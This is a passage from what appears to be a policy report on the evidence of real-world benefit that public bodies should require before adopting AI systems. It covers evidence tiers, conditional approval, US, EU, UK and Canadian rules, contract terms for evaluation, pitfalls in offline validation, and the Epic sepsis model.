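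A trial that finds no benefit can receive five padlocks. Under ESSA, the same trial would not earn the product a rating, so a buyer looking through a list of rated products might never learn of it. The foundation also uses padlocks in its Teaching and Learning Toolkit, which summarises whole bodies of research, and removes some where too few of the studies were independent. But padlocks measure only confidence in a result about attainment. They don't measure whether the product is safe or how much proof it should have had before launch.

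England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, instead bases the evidence it asks for on what a product does. Its Evidence Standards Framework for digital health, revised in 2022 to cover AI more fully, has three tiers. Tier A is for products that help the health system run, such as appointment-booking software. Tier B is for products that help people look after their own health, such as symptom diaries. Tier C products diagnose or treat a condition, or influence how clinicians manage one, and they need the most evidence, including studies of the benefit the company claims. NICE also asks for a plan to track use and performance over time, which partly addresses the problem of changing versions.

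Linking evidence to function and risk is an improvement, because a booking system and a cancer detector shouldn't face the same test. But a product's stated function depends on who describes it. A vendor could call a benefits score a tool for sorting the queue, which sounds administrative, even if officials treat a high score as proof of fraud. It could present an advice chatbot as a source of general information even if people use it to decide whether to call an ambulance. The public body should assign the tier itself, based on how people will actually use the product and what happens to the people affected when it is wrong.

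### Approval with a deadline

Tiers imply that a product either has enough evidence or doesn't. Conditional approval is a third option that allows use for a fixed time while someone gathers the missing evidence.

NICE does this through early value assessment, which it introduced in 2022. It can recommend that the NHS use a promising product while evidence accumulates, restrict it to research, or advise against it. In January 2025 NICE conditionally recommended four AI tools that help urgent care staff spot fractures on X-rays. In 2023 it was more cautious about AI that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer in patients referred by their GPs. It asked for more research and said that hospitals already using such software should continue only as part of an evaluation, with a clinician reviewing the images. The NHS trial of chest X-ray alerts found faster reports but no clearly faster diagnoses,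 which suggests that the caution was sensible.

Germany has gone further by tying public insurance coverage to the decision. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps from an official directory, and public insurers have to pay for them. A company that can't yet prove a benefit may apply for a provisional listing if it has promising early data and a plan for a proper study. Once listed, it has 12 months to prove the benefit, and the regulator can extend this by up to another 12. If it fails, its app is removed from the directory.

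By the end of 2024 the directory had admitted close to 70 apps, most of them provisionally at first. About 40 had a permanent listing and about ten had been removed. The removals show that the deadline has some force, unlike the open-ended promise of study in ESSA's lowest tier. But not every removed app failed its trial, since companies also withdraw apps for commercial reasons. A permanent listing doesn't prove a large benefit either. Many of the trials compared an app with usual care or a waiting list, and the patients knew which group they were in, which can exaggerate the benefit when results rely on how people say they feel.

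The German scheme also let companies set their own price for the first year, so insurers could pay the most for an app while they still knew little about it. A public body could instead pay a reduced price until the evidence is available.

If every benefit office adopts the score during the provisional period, there will be no offices left to compare them with, and the evidence that the approval was supposed to produce will be much harder to get. Conditional approval should therefore cover only some of the offices, name the study and who will pay for it, and end automatically unless someone decides to renew it. Those offices also have to keep enough staff to go back to the old method, or the agency won't be able to switch the system off when the approval ends.

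### Matching the evidence to the stakes

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes five levels of evidence for AI in any field: (1) tests by the developer, (2) checks against past cases, (3) an independent audit, (4) a monitored field trial, and (5) certification with continuing review. The required level depends on how serious and how reversible the decision is. A study aid that people can override needs level 2 or 3. Systems that determine welfare eligibility or grades need a field trial and then certification.

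The principle is right, but the scheme's "field trial" is a limited launch with monitoring and doesn't require a comparison group. An agency could log every complaint, satisfy the fourth level and still not know whether claimants would have been better off under the old system.

Judgements about an error's severity and reversibility should also count the harm people suffer before someone notices and corrects it. For wrongful refusals, correction can take as long as an appeal. An office can later pay a wrongly stopped benefit with interest, but the back payment won't return a family's home if they have been evicted in the meantime.

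The number of people affected matters for a different reason. A trial costs about the same however many people use the system afterwards, so it is easier to justify for a larger system. A £1 million trial costs £500 per person if the system will serve 2,000 people, and £1 per person if it will serve a million. A small charity piloting a chatbot can therefore reasonably skip a study that a national tax office couldn't justify skipping. Scale alone isn't a reason for pessimism, because doubling the number of people doubles the possible benefit as well as the possible harm.

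The evidence for a system can be weaker if people can opt out of it, can tell when it is failing them, and have somewhere else to go. A citizen who distrusts a chatbot can ring the phone line if it still has staff, but one who gets a confidently worded wrong answer has no reason to ring. Claimants can't opt out of being scored, so a benefits score should need stronger evidence than a chatbot whose errors would be equally harmful.

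Stronger evidence can mean a better study design or a narrower range of uncertainty about harm. The claim about the benefits score included a promise that wrongful refusals would not rise for claimants who need an interpreter. An agency might require the trial's 95% interval to rule out a rise of more than half a percentage point. If the trial found no change, an interval from −0.4 to 0.4 points would pass, but one from −2 to 2 would fail. Making the interval five times narrower takes roughly 25 times as many claimants, which is expensive, so it makes sense to insist on it only for the harms that matter most.

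The same reasoning can justify requiring less proof of benefit. AI Consult appeared to reduce treatment failures, though the result could be due to chance. Because the tool is cheap and leaves the decision to a clinician, a probable benefit may be enough to justify continuing to use it while a larger trial runs, but it would not be enough for a system that could stop someone's income.

### The price of a year's delay

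Suppose an agency expects to use a benefits score for three years. If the score works, it will prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. If it is faulty, it will cause an extra 2,000 a year, and without a comparison group nobody will notice until the three years end. The agency thinks there is a 60% chance it works. It can launch the score everywhere now, or try it in a tenth of its offices for a year and launch it everywhere only if it works. For simplicity, assume the trial always shows correctly whether the score works.

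| Wrongful refusals over three years | If the score works | If it is faulty | Average at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere now | 3,000 prevented | 6,000 caused | 600 caused |
| Trial first | 2,100 prevented | 200 caused | 1,180 prevented |

The trial is clearly the better choice, but if the score works, 900 people will be wrongly refused who would not have been with an immediate launch.

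Either of two changes to the assumptions reverses the answer. If the agency were 90% sure that the score works, launching now would prevent 2,100 refusals on average, compared with 1,870 for the trial. The break-even point is about 87%. If the agency could reliably detect a faulty score within three months and withdraw it, an immediate launch would prevent 1,600 on average even at the original 60%. Much of the disagreement over how much evidence to require is therefore about how reliable earlier tests are and how quickly officials would notice and fix a failure.

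People who stress the harms of waiting have a strong point about the 900. The 900 are hard to see, because someone refused under the old system never learns that a better one was being tested, and nobody holds an inquiry into these cases. Strict standards also cost small companies more than large ones, as *The Evidence Ladder* acknowledges. If only about five in 53 education companies can meet a tier, a demanding rule could leave schools choosing among the few firms that can afford to run their own trials. Some also worry that trials are too slow for software that changes every few months.

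On the other side, *The Evidence Ladder* argues that thinly tested systems reverse the burden of proof, because people must show they were harmed while vendors rarely have to show that their products work. It cites the UK's pandemic grading algorithm, which adjusted teachers' predictions using each school's past results and lowered the grades of many students from less advantaged schools. The government backed down after protests, but some students had already lost opportunities. This history is a reason to doubt that an agency would catch a faulty benefits score in three months.

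They may also think it is worse for the state to wrong someone with a new system than to leave an old wrong uncorrected, particularly when the person had no way to opt out. If each refusal the score causes in the example counts twice as much as one it prevents, the trial comes out ahead even when the agency is 90% sure, by 1,850 to 1,500. Doubling seems defensible when people can't opt out, but giving the new harms unlimited weight does not, because the state is also responsible for the old system's refusals, and the families who go without money are no better off for having been refused by a person.

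The delay is often shorter than it looks because few agencies can train staff and connect software in every office at once. An agency that needs a year to install the score anyway would lose very little by drawing lots to decide which offices go first.

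## What laws, guidance and contracts already require

Rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada already specify what a public body must produce before it uses AI for something important. Most of these rules require documents, such as a description of the risks and a plan for managing them, but very few require evidence that people will be better off.

### US rules for high-impact AI

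The main US rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that many uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding who gets benefits, detecting benefit fraud and assessing defendants for bail. Having a human make the final decision doesn't automatically exempt a system. If an agency thinks a listed use isn't high-impact, an official has to explain why in writing.

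For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before launch, write an impact assessment and monitor performance afterwards. It must also train staff, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal and take feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment comes close to requiring evidence of a field effect, because it must describe the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". But the agency only has to state what it expects, and can support this with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". An office buying the benefits score could probably comply by writing a few paragraphs on why ranking claims should speed up payments. The required tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes, but they don't need a comparison group. An agency without access to the model may send its test cases to the vendor and accept the vendor's results.

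Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are small and temporary, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. The exemption makes sense because agencies would use pilots to gather evidence. But the memo doesn't limit a pilot's size or length, or require agencies to measure anything during it.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year.

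Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch the systems off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 of them had done by about that date. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems and stopped using four others. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither published an update nor replied. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

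Some agencies relabelled systems so that the rules no longer applied. The Department of Energy decided that its two deployed high-impact uses, both general Microsoft assistants, weren't high-impact after all. That may well be right, because an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But relabelling a system is much cheaper than testing it, and the agency that would pay for the tests is the one that chooses the label. This may be one reason FedScoop found hardly any waivers.

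Two federal agencies have since taken steps that could weaken these rules. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening job applicants, but in August the government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that in October, Homeland Security authorized its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses.

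Staff cuts also threaten the requirement for human oversight, according to an Agriculture Department IT official quoted in K. Sophie Will's 2026 news report, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. If an agency tests a system with an official checking every output and then cuts that official's job, the test results no longer apply to the service.

### The older evaluation laws

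Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that US law already gives agencies the duty and the authority to evaluate AI properly, although legislators wrote most of it without AI in mind. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure their results against them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to list the questions they most need answered and publish plans for significant evaluations. OMB's guidance on that Act describes randomised trials and quasi-experiments as the gold standard for measuring impact. Procurement rules let agencies ask for a prototype and test it before committing to a purchase.

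The paper draws on these laws because the usual ways of assessing AI can't show whether it caused an outcome. The first two columns of the table below follow the paper's classification, and the third applies it to the benefits score.

| Method | Can it show cause? | What an office might learn about the score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | No | How well it ranks past claims |
| Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) | No | Whether a dishonest claimant could fool it |
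| Impact assessment | No | Whom officials expect it to help or harm |
| Auditing | No | Whether it misjudges some groups more often |
| Quality assurance | No | Whether it still meets the standard in the contract |
| Performance measurement | No | Whether waiting times are on target |
| Pilot testing and randomised trials | Yes | Whether eligible people get paid sooner because of it |

An agency could carry out everything in M-25-21 using only methods marked "no", and still not know whether its system helps anyone.

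The "yes" for pilot testing applies only if the pilot has a comparison group. Quality assurance can also show causation if the office withholds the score from a random sample of claims and compares the results, an option Ho and colleagues mention.

A trial in Colorado shows why a control group is useful. Stanford researchers worked with the state's labour department to test a generative AI assistant that helps staff establish the facts of a benefit claim. Staff liked the assistant, and results were better than in the past. The researchers had expected it to save time, but the randomised comparison didn't show that it did. An agency that had asked only whether staff were satisfied would have bought the assistant for a benefit that the trial didn't find. The assistant may have made different reviewers' work more consistent, which would be valuable in itself because a claimant's income shouldn't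 depend on who reviews the claim.

The law already calls for evaluation, but there is little of it, partly because agencies set their own goals under the 1993 Act and many learned to choose goals they could meet. In 2023 the Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in 164 days on average. It took 218 days, and its goal for 2025 became 215. The plan that contains this goal stresses automation as a way to reduce the backlog, but includes no measure of how accurate the automated tools are. If a tool sped up decisions by wrongly refusing more people, the average processing time would still improve.

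Another example is a system that US border officials use to pick out travellers and cargo that may be a threat. The Department of Homeland Security reported that the system was beating all its performance targets. The targets covered measures such as how often the system was running and how many travellers officials had stopped from boarding, but not how often it flagged innocent people. A system that raised more false alarms could do better on the boarding measure.

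The Evidence Act has a different weakness because it lets agencies decide what is significant enough to evaluate. Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. Ho and colleagues also found no mention of AI in the latest plans from seven other agencies, including Social Security and the Department of Justice. The Department of Veterans Affairs did include a question that touched on AI, but it was about how widely staff and patients had adopted digital health tools.

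Agencies also lack money for evaluation. The commission whose work led to the Evidence Act wanted to let agencies spend a small share of programme budgets on it, but Congress left that out of the Act. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. A central team, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, had completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015, but it no longer exists under the Trump administration.

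"Mandate" therefore seems slightly too strong a word. The 1993 Act requires reports and the 2018 Act requires plans, but neither forces an agency to find out whether a particular AI system works. Agencies have all the legal authority they need to run a trial, but they can easily avoid running one. Ho and colleagues propose that agencies treat every high-impact AI system as significant by default, which would close much of this gap if it were funded. Basing the duty on the statutes would also make it more durable, because a new administration can rescind an OMB memo but needs Congress to repeal an Act.

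### Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU's AI Act is binding law and places heavy duties on those who sell or use "high-risk" systems. These include systems that mark exams, assess eligibility for public benefits, prioritise emergency calls or help judges apply the law. A company selling one must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and test it against measures chosen in advance. The public body using it must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it operates and keep its logs.

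Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body also has to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes how the body will use the system, for how long and on whom, what harm could result, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. A good assessment might stop a bad project, but it is a forecast. Neither the assessment nor the company's tests have to show that the service will work better than it did before.

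These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, including those for schools, benefits and courts. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The impact assessment probably also moves to December 2027, as Agent Liability EU expected before the amendments passed.

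Hospitals may face different rules. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* notes that the European Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where other laws, such as those on medical devices, already impose similar ones. Before the new dates, a European benefit office introducing a score must still follow data protection law, which can require an assessment of risks to individuals but not proof of benefit.

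The UK government comes closest to asking for evidence of effect, but only as advice, and a department that ignores it doesn't have to stop using an AI system. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's general manual on evaluation. It tells evaluators to look first for a way to run an experiment, and to use other methods only if that isn't feasible or appropriate. It says many AI projects are likely to need more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because they are untested and carry unusual risks. It also says experiments can be easier with software, since a department can control exactly who gets access and when.

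Central government departments in the UK have to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with them directly. The template for these records, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers why the department uses the tool, what it did before, what alternatives it considered, what data the tool uses and what part humans play. The records should therefore give an outsider most of what they would need to identify the right comparison, but the department doesn't have to make it. Publication has also been slow. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

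Canada requires more scrutiny of automated decisions that could have more serious effects. Before a federal department automates all or part of a decision about someone, it must complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The score places the system at one of four levels, from level I, for decisions with little impact that are easy to reverse, to level IV, for those with very serious and irreversible effects. At least one outside expert must review a system at level II or III, and at least two must review one at level IV. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve a level IV system.

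Canadian departments must also publish information on how effective their automated systems are at meeting the programme's objectives, which few other rules require. But a system's impact level doesn't determine what kind of study the department must do, so a department could report average processing times for a level IV system without comparing them with anything. A stronger rule would keep the questionnaire and require a comparison group at levels III and IV.

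### What the contract has to allow

A public body can't evaluate an AI system if the contract forbids evaluation, whatever the law says. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent US law school that nearly bought a generative AI product under terms prohibiting any "test or review" of it. The school, which employs experts on AI governance, got the restriction removed at the last minute. A small benefit office facing a launch deadline might never have noticed the restriction.

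US federal agencies have some protection from contract terms that restrict evaluation or the sharing of test results. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires vendors to provide the "access and time necessary for agencies to complete independent evaluation", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Contracts also can't stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its product or what the tests found. Ho and colleagues point out that "internally" may not cover outsiders, such as a university team running a trial for the agency. They think agencies can already share this information with evaluators they hire, but a contract that names outside evaluators would remove the ambiguity.

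The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying, has a newer contract clause for products built on large language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend its use at any time. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, so a ban on testing in a covered product's terms should have no force.

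These rights are useful but aren't enough for a field trial, because an automated test examines only the model. The clause also applies only to products that contain a language model, so it wouldn't cover the benefits score if the score came from an ordinary statistical model.

The rules on updates leave another gap. A vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes the product more biased, less safe or less accurate, but doesn't have to report one it considers an improvement. Yet an "improved" model might produce explanations so persuasive that officials stop checking its output, and the results of an earlier trial would then no longer apply. An agency planning a trial should require notice before every model change and the right to keep the tested version until the trial ends.

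The government's testing rights also need limits. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft of the clause let the government test models without showing vendors the questions in advance. This is good practice, because a vendor can't tune its model to questions it hasn't seen. But the final clause also allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it doesn't explain. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors whose content they dislike. Agencies can avoid that suspicion by publishing the test criteria, even if they keep the questions secret.

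Contracts should also settle who pays if a system has to be removed. When the government ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms, GSA caps what the vendor owes for removing the system at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the vendor would pay at most $500,000 toward removal, but an agency that has dismantled its old process could face a much larger bill. Officials who know this may be reluctant to act on a bad result.

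Evaluators also need logs, which may be deleted before they can use them. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that whether AI material counts as a federal record depends on how an agency uses it, and that staff can destroy some short-lived records once nobody needs them. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to keep logs for at least six months. The claim about the benefits score covers twelve months, so an office that kept logs for only the minimum period would have lost half the evidence showing which benefit claims the score moved up the queue. It is safer to keep the logs until the evaluation is complete and restrict who can see personal data.

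### Who should do the evaluating

M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer for each impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have had no role in developing the system. Such a reviewer can catch an obvious mistake but may find it harder to tell the agency's leaders that a flagship project doesn't work.

Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies could require vendors to hire outside evaluators, and cite an experiment with factories in India as evidence that independent auditors are more truthful. But all the auditors in that experiment, by Esther Duflo and co-authors, were outsiders. In the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors became more honest when researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some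 of their work. So the vendor can contribute to the cost, but the public body or a third party should choose the evaluator and control the payments.

The evaluator should also register a plan in advance. Since 2007, US law has required many drug and device trials to be registered and their results reported, but no similar rule covers a trial of software in a benefit office. The contract can require a public plan before launch and publication of the results by a fixed date, whatever they are. The vendor could have a month to correct errors and protect trade secrets, but could not block publication.

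Publishing results matters most when a trial finds no benefit. If Colorado's result had stayed private, another state could have bought a similar assistant because its staff liked the demonstration.

The Public Accounts Committee found that the UK government has no systematic way to gather and share what it learns from its AI pilots. In *Do we need a 'What Works Centre' for public sector AI?* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a centre modelled on the UK's What Works centres, which review evidence on subjects such as education and crime prevention. The centre would start from a problem, such as slow benefits assessments, and compare AI tools with other ways of solving it. It could also record which tools public bodies have tried and what they learned.

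The case for such a centre is strong, because hundreds of local councils may be considering the same few products and most can't afford their own trials. But it would start with very little evidence to review, whereas NICE, the oldest What Works centre, can draw on hundreds of thousands of studies. The new centre would also have to commission trials, which costs far more than summarising them.

It would also need funding that a new government couldn't easily cut off. Ho and colleagues point to MDRC, a non-profit that the Ford Foundation and US federal agencies set up in the 1970s to run randomised trials of social programmes. They propose an equivalent for AI, with charitable foundations paying for trials that agencies struggle to fund from their own budgets.

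## Testing on benchmarks and past records

Once an agency has secured the right to test a system, it can start testing before anyone depends on the system. In an offline test, evaluators run the system on stored cases or benchmark questions, and nobody acts on the answers. The test takes days or weeks and puts no claimant at risk, so it makes sense to do it before paying for a trial.

Offline tests are best at ruling systems out. If a benefits fraud score can't separate last year's fraudulent claims from the honest ones, it is unlikely to do better next year. The tests can also reveal that a system works worse for some groups, and help an agency set the threshold above which an official looks into a claim. They can't establish what effect a system has in use, because no official or claimant takes part. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda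 and Schwartz, 2026) recommends separating the questions that a system's outputs can answer from those that require observing it in use. For example, an offline test can show whether the fraud score is equally accurate for claimants who need an interpreter, but an agency has to observe officials using the score to learn whether they treat a high one as proof.

### Running the test

The agency should draw the test cases from its own records and use only cases the developer has never seen. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, which uses data from the population the developer worked with, from external validation, which uses data from people in another place, period or setting. An agency needs external validation because its claimants are not the population the developer worked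 with.

The test cases should also be more recent than the training cases. Suppose a fraud ring filed 50 near-identical claims in March. If evaluators split the year's claims at random, some of the 50 end up in the training data and the rest in the test data, and the model gets credit for recognising near-copies of claims it was trained on. Training on claims up to December and testing on claims from January onwards largely prevents this, and it matches how the agency will use the model, which is to score new claims. Evaluators should run the final test only once. If a vendor tries 20 versions on the same cases and submits the best, that version's result is probably partly due to luck.

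A common summary of the results is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent claim higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. The model's probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 20 in 100 of the claims it gives a 20% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. Van Calster's team illustrate the difference with ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUROC of 0.91 in an outside test. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new estimates would choose limited surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

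Evaluators should repeat these checks for each group that the claim mentions, which takes more data than people expect. If 1% of 10,000 test claims are fraudulent and a tenth of claimants need an interpreter, the test contains only about ten fraudulent claims from that group. Missing three of them instead of one would cut the detection rate from 90% to 70%.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a chatbot needs to be tested on the same questions several times. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on each of two runs but misses a different 10 each time. It answered only 80 correctly both times, and a citizen who asks once can't know whether their question is one it consistently gets right.

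In a stress test, testers change a detail that shouldn't affect the decisions and count how many decisions change. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing systems before launch, gives the examples of recording a diagnosis under a broader code and reporting a lab result in different units. A benefit office could restate weekly income as a monthly figure, and a chatbot's testers could add spelling mistakes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that multiple-choice tests alone can misrepresent how a model will behave. Testers should therefore use the chatbot as the public will, with the same instructions, search tools and open-ended questions.

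### When most of the flags are wrong

A score can do well on the usual measures and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1% of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A fraud score has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the fraudulent claims, and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, which means about 85% of the flagged claims would be honest.

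| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, only 900, or 15%, have committed fraud. Honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

The vendor may have seen a much better figure. In a test file with 500 fraudulent claims and 500 honest ones, the same score would flag 450 of the fraudulent claims and 25 of the honest ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because the score classifies about 95% of the 100,000 claims correctly, while a score that never flagged anyone would classify about 99% correctly.

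A flagged claim is 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random, so the score is a reasonable way to choose whom to phone with a few questions. It would be a very bad reason to stop someone's payments automatically.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error causes, rather than on a statistical formula that treats the errors as equal. A common threshold for ADNEX is a 10% risk of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. Clinicians from different countries disagreed widely, suggesting thresholds from 5% to 40%.

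The fraud score flags 5.5 honest people for each fraudulent one. It is worth using if the agency thinks that catching one fraud justifies investigating up to nine honest claimants, but if the limit is four, the agency would do better to flag nobody. Net benefit measures this by subtracting the false alarms, weighted by their harm, from the frauds caught. Counting each false alarm as a ninth of a catch gives 900 − 550 = 350, while counting it as a quarter gives 900 − 1,238 = −338. The weight is a judgement about how the state should treat honest people, so the agency should set and publish it instead of accepting the vendor's default threshold.

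### How a good score misleads

Careful arithmetic doesn't help if the test is flawed. The test questions may have been in a language model's training data, so the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the research, says that most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap. An agency can write new questions from recent cases and keep them private. It can also change the income figures in a published example so that the memorised answer is wrong.

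Past decisions are a poor standard for judging a model's accuracy. If officials got 100 of 1,000 old decisions wrong, a model that copied them exactly would score 100%, while a model that decided every case correctly would score 90%. Proxy measures cause similar problems. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a widely used US health score that predicted spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients with poorer access to care had lower spending, so the score made them less likely to get extra help. A better standard is the judgment of experts who review a sample of cases without seeing the original decision.

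Past records sometimes lack the true outcome for most people. An agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it. Suppose investigators checked 5,000 of 100,000 claims and found 600 frauds, while another 400 went unnoticed among the unchecked claims. If evaluators treat every unchecked claim as honest, they will count it as an error when a score correctly flags one of those 400. The problem is harder for courts, which learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. A benefit office can at least investigate a random sample, but 2,000 random checks would find only about 20 frauds, which is enough to expose a very bad score but not to compare two decent ones.

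Stored records also contain information that nobody had at the time of the decision. One model in the RISED tests achieved an AUROC of 0.964 in identifying people with diagnosed diabetes, largely because its inputs included HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure. A clinic might not have that result before diagnosis. In a benefits file, a code that investigators add after they open a case might reveal the outcome. Evaluators need to rebuild each record as it stood when the official had to decide.

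A pattern that holds in one population can fail in another. Frequent changes of address might be a sign of fraud in one city but ordinary in a town with many seasonal farm workers. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that performed well in development, but its AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUROC to 0.75.

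An average score counts every error equally. A chatbot that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly may have made its 50 mistakes about office opening hours or about appeal deadlines. Someone given the wrong opening hours can come back another day, but someone given the wrong deadline may lose the right to appeal. Before they see the results, testers should rank the kinds of error by their consequences and set a separate limit for the worst ones.

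### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these problems affected a tool for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018. It estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

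*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan, covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

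Even the correct alerts often came too late to add much. Of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught, only 183 were patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many during the first wave of COVID-19, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

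In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, yet "we know that clinicians miss sepsis," Singh said. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

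Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Vendor figures are sometimes accurate, however. Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate achieved 0.79 in outside tests, close to the company's figure of 0.80, while its end-of-life model achieved 0.76 against the company's 0.89. A buyer could not have told from the company's figures alone which of them to trust.

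In 2022 Epic released a second version, which changed the method, addressed the earlier criticisms and let hospitals tune the model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, and the new version outperformed the old one in all four systems.

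The new version still needed local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The definition of sepsis used to check the alerts was also still imperfect, because it counted only patients who received antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

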